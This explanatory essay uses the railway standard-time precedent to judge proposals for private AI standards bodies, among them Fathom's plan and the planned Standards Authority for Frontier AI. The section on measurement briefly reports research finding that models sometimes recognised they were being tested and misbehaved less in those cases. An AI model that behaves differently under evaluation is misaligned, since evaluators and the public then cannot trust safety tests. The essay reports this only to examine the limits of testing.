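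## Industry standards for AI and the railway precedent

Job applicants, and patients whose hospital suffers a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, can't protect themselves by switching to a rival chatbot, so someone has to write rules for the companies that make these systems. Several American proposals would have private bodies do much of that work. One cites the railways' adoption of standard time in 1883 as evidence that private bodies set rules well.

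### Fathom's argument

Fathom is an American organisation that works on AI policy. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, its chief strategy officer, Freedman, calls private governance a key to the success of the railways, finance and the internet. Freedman writes that conflicting local times caused missed trains and collisions until the railway companies agreed on time zones, which the federal government wrote into law only 35 years later.

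Fathom wants states to license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to audit AI companies. These organisations would write and revise best practices and certify developers that chose to apply and followed them. A certified developer sued for negligence over an injury or property damage would have what Fathom calls legal clarity, which presumably means the claim would be harder to win. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill to authorise such organisations, with Fathom's support.

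The railway example supports this plan only if the railways managed without the state and understood the problem better than legislators did, and if AI companies are now in a similar position.

Some of Freedman's history is wrong, and one mistake weakens Fathom's case. Freedman writes that all British railway companies adopted railway time in 1880, but they began adopting it in the 1840s, and Parliament made it the legal time in 1880. Britain is therefore another country where private agreement came decades before the law.

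| Freedman's account | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| People told the time by the sun until the early 1880s | American towns mostly kept mean time, which clocks show and the sun does not |
| North America had at least 144 time zones | It had at least that many local times, but only about 50 railway times |
| The variety gave the railways major headaches | Railway managers said in 1873 that it needed no immediate action |
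| Collisions became more and more frequent because of it | Each line needed one time for its own trains, and any time would do |
| All American railways came together in 1883 | Nearly all did, and by the end of 1884 only two short lines were outside the system |
| The zones have hardly changed since | The meridians are the same, but the eastern zone now includes Ohio and most of Michigan |
| Federal law came 35 years later | It did, but about fifteen states and most large cities acted earlier |

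Freedman also leaves out the role of state and city governments. The railways adopted standard time without a federal law, but the threat of state legislation pushed them to act, and city councils changed the public clocks.

The railways knew more than legislators about running trains, but outsiders proposed hour-wide time zones and campaigned for them. The industry's own managers at first rejected the idea.

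### Are AI companies in the railways' position?

A railway that got the time wrong could wreck its own trains, kill its staff and lose passengers. By contrast, if an AI model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer still has some reason to be careful, because it may lose customers or face a lawsuit.

Anyone with a watch could check whether a station kept the new time, but outsiders can't see whether a developer tested a model thoroughly before releasing it or how the developer interpreted a worrying result.

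Almost any meridian would have worked for standard time if everyone had used it, but AI developers can all agree on how much risk is acceptable and still be wrong.

A town could refuse standard time, as Bangor did, without harming Boston, but a country that bans an AI model is still exposed to what people elsewhere do with it.

AI developers also have more reason to break a shared agreement than railways did. Two railways that shared a time had nothing to gain by breaking the agreement, but safety testing delays a product, so each developer is tempted to skip it while its rivals test. Suppose two developers each choose whether to spend a month testing a new model. In each cell, the first number is what developer A gets and the second is what developer B gets.

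| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips the tests** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B both do better if both test than if neither does. But each gains one point by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so a promise to test won't last without other support. A penalty would work if it took more than one point from a cheat on average. If an inspector catches one cheat in four, the fine has to be worth more than four points. A reward of more than one point for testing would also work. Fathom's legal clarity is such a reward, though people with a claim against the developer would pay part of its cost.

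Some AI standards do resemble railway time. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. OpenAI, a rival, adopted it within about four months, although no law required it, because a tool built for one company's models would then work with the other's. Fathom cites a similar case, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has maintained the internet's basic protocols since 1986. A computer that ignores those protocols can't exchange data with the rest, so nobody has to punish its owner. The railway precedent is good evidence that companies can write this kind of standard for themselves, but much weaker evidence about tests for dangerous models.

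### From the G7 to a Standards Authority

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models it covered, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). But the order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

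On 17 June the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned them not to cede their responsibilities to AI labs like OpenAI. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the companies' aim as avoiding a different set of rules in every country, much as railways wanted a single time along the line.

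The executives agreed that common rules were needed but disagreed about who should enforce them. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block model releases from its first day. Altman proposed an international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

On 14 July, Hassabis published a detailed plan for an AI watchdog based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers fund and that regulates them under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first volunteer their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, they could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Hassabis hoped to have the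 body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says the draft order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

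OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to launch one without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time.

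According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some. Candidates to lead it included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former advisers to both Trump and Biden, though the group had not yet approached all of them. Stan (2026) noted at the end of September, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that its enforcement powers were still undefined. No launch seems to have been reported by early December, though the companies' timetable runs into 2027.

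The railways agreed on a standard in 1883 to keep governments out. If these reports are right, the AI companies asked for federal oversight and turned to a private body when they couldn't get it. They may still have wanted to avoid state laws. A bipartisan draft bill that appeared in June would temporarily suspend some of those laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A recognised industry standard would make such a bill easier to defend.

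### Speed, expertise and who pays

Supporters of an industry body mainly argue that it would be faster and better informed than a government agency. Models change several times a year, much faster than Congress usually legislates. The people who know how to test the newest models mostly work for the companies that make them, and an industry-funded body could pay enough to hire some of them. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought Hassabis's plan better than direct federal regulation, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

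Some supporters also want to keep the tests away from politicians. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. CAISI's recent history gives this argument some support. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that his successor resigned after about three months.

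The critics include people who want strict rules and people who fear them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those laboratories, but the worry is reasonable because the Authority would define "frontier" and so decide which companies its rules covered. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of testing but could later come under standards they had not helped to write. Towns at the edges of the railways' time zones were in much the same position in 1883.

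FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG works on lawsuits against brokers, so it has an interest in finding fault, but its figures came from public records.

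Even so, FINRA has powers that the planned Authority would lack. American law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels is more or less out of business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If a body copied FINRA but left out the SEC, its members could resign. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, saw the point of starting with voluntary testing but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making testing compulsory.

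Brookings similarly wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part and the resulting rules are enforceable. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which blacklists countries that don't cooperate. It also cites the Basel Committee's rules for banks, though it wrongly says the G7 created the committee after the 2008 crisis. Central bankers from a slightly larger group of countries set it up in 1974.

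Voluntary standards can take hold without legal enforcement, so Brookings goes too far in calling them mere suggestions. Most large American cities adopted standard time within months, though no federal law required it. Enforcement matters when someone gains by breaking the rule, as a developer does by releasing an untested model. Brookings has a stronger argument for including civil society in writing the standards. It wants them to cover how companies treat competitors, customers and the developers who depend on them, and companies have no reason to write those rules by themselves.

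Fathom's own polling is also awkward for the Authority. It found that 65 per cent of voters would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails, but only 50 per cent would trust the companies alone and 45 per cent the federal government. Fathom campaigns for such coalitions and chose the questions, but the Authority, as reported, is closer to companies acting alone.

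### Why AI has no metre

An inspector can check a shopkeeper's metre stick against a more accurate one, but there is no equivalent for AI models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. The three include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former AI adviser at the US standards institute NIST.

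AI has no standard unit of capability or danger. Testers usually report the share of tasks a model completes, which depends on the tasks they chose and how they presented them. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared different versions of a widely used multiple-choice exam called MMLU. One of Meta's models scored about 64 per cent in one version and 49 per cent in another, on the same questions. The first version compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, and the second compared those it gave to the full text of the answers. Grain buyers similarly got different amounts from the same bushel measure depending on whether they levelled or heaped it, but AI testers had not yet agreed on the size of the measure.

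Tests also become less useful over time. When researchers published the MMLU exam in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, got about 44 per cent of the answers right. GPT-4 got about 86 per cent in 2023. Later models scored so close to the top that their results barely differed, partly because some of the official answers were wrong. Models may also have been trained on the published questions, since developers use text from the internet as training data.

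A short test can also easily miss rare failures. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get a model to help with an attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. With a million such attempts a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 successes a day. Nguyen and colleagues complain that testers often leave this kind of uncertainty out of their results.

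Unlike a brass weight, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found that models sometimes reasoned that they were probably in a test, and misbehaved less when they did. The developer may also change a model after it has passed a test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want certifiers to approve a company's process and keep monitoring its models, instead of certifying one model on one day. They also want any new body to state plainly that its early results are provisional.

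AI developers build many of the tests themselves, and outside evaluators usually get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The NSA's test of cyber capabilities will be independent of the companies, but it is classified. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published list of dangerous questions would help attackers and let developers train models to pass. But it also means the public would have to trust the developers and the NSA about the results, whereas anyone in Paris could check a measuring stick against the marble metre in the wall.

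The researchers Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs criticise people who treat AI tests as if they were agreed standards. A test often starts as a convenient tool for one research group. Once buyers, journalists and officials rely on its scores, its designers have in effect decided what counts as a capable or safe model, though nobody gave them that role. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find it unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should do it.

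### Engineers' committees since the 1880s

Engineers have written safety rules with imperfect measurements before. In *Engineering Rules* (2019), the historian JoAnne Yates and the political scientist Craig Murphy trace private standard-setting from the engineering societies of the 1880s to the internet. Committees that included a product's makers, its buyers, and engineers with no commercial stake usually wrote the standards. Members tried to answer objections until nearly everyone could accept the result, and companies could then choose whether to use it.

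Steel rails are an early example of an industry standard. In the late nineteenth century, railways and steelmakers argued about why rails broke, and the American Society for Testing Materials, founded in 1898, brought them together to write specifications. The society came to insist that producers should not outnumber the other members of such committees. The railways had set standard time without consulting the towns, but as customers for steel they wanted a say in what their suppliers promised.

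Consensus was sometimes hard to reach. In the 1960s engineers failed to agree on one standard for colour television because governments and manufacturers were already backing rival systems, and the world ended up with three. Sea-Land and Matson, the two American lines that had done most to develop shipping containers, used 35-foot and 24-foot boxes, but the international standard, agreed after years of negotiation, adopted neither length. Formal committees could also be too slow. An official international design for computer networks lost to the internet's protocols, which were already running, and from the 1980s many companies formed smaller consortia to write standards faster.

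The planned Authority resembles those consortia more than the older committees. That suits a standard such as the Model Context Protocol, where outsiders lose little if the members choose badly. For safety rules, steam boilers are probably a better precedent than clocks or computer networks. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and in 1907 the state passed a law on boiler safety. Other states wrote different rules, which annoyed manufacturers. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee to draft a uniform code, and states began writing the code into law after it was published in 1915. The engineers worked out the details after a legislature had already required boilermakers to follow safety rules.

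The boiler engineers also had a unit, pounds of pressure per square inch. An inspector could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its working limit and look for leaks.

### What the law has taken over so far

Lawmakers have begun to ratify industry standards much sooner for AI than they did for time zones. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company's statement of the dangers it will test for and what it will do about them. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). By then California had made such frameworks a legal requirement.

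Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and of "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature therefore required a kind of document that the companies had invented but let each company decide its content, as if Congress had required every railway to publish its time without setting a standard time.

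New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The draft federal bill might suspend some of these state laws before they have much effect.

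The European Union has worked in the opposite order. Its AI Act sets out general duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Once the EU has officially recognised one of their standards, a company that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Their committees are open to more than the largest producers. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) notes that Gealy, who works for the safety organisation SaferAI, is co-editing their standard on risk management. Gealy also edits an international standard on testing language models.

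The European committees missed their original deadline of 2025, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Standards bodies usually charge for their documents, but in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that the public must have free access to standards of this kind because they form part of EU law. People affected by a hiring system should therefore be able to read the rules it has to meet.

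CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the separate efforts by the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Nations as a "cacophony". allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and the organisation AICE Africa opened a centre in Mbabane, with plans for a laboratory to test AI systems against local conditions. A chatbot that gives sound health advice in American English may do worse in siSwati, so some variety in the tests is useful, as local bushel measures sometimes were.

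The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and the auditors will need standards to apply. The Standards Authority plans both to write standards for frontier developers and to certify the auditors who check those developers. If it opens on time and nobody else has a usable standard by then, the three companies' rules could determine what the state law requires in practice, without the legislature having voted on them.
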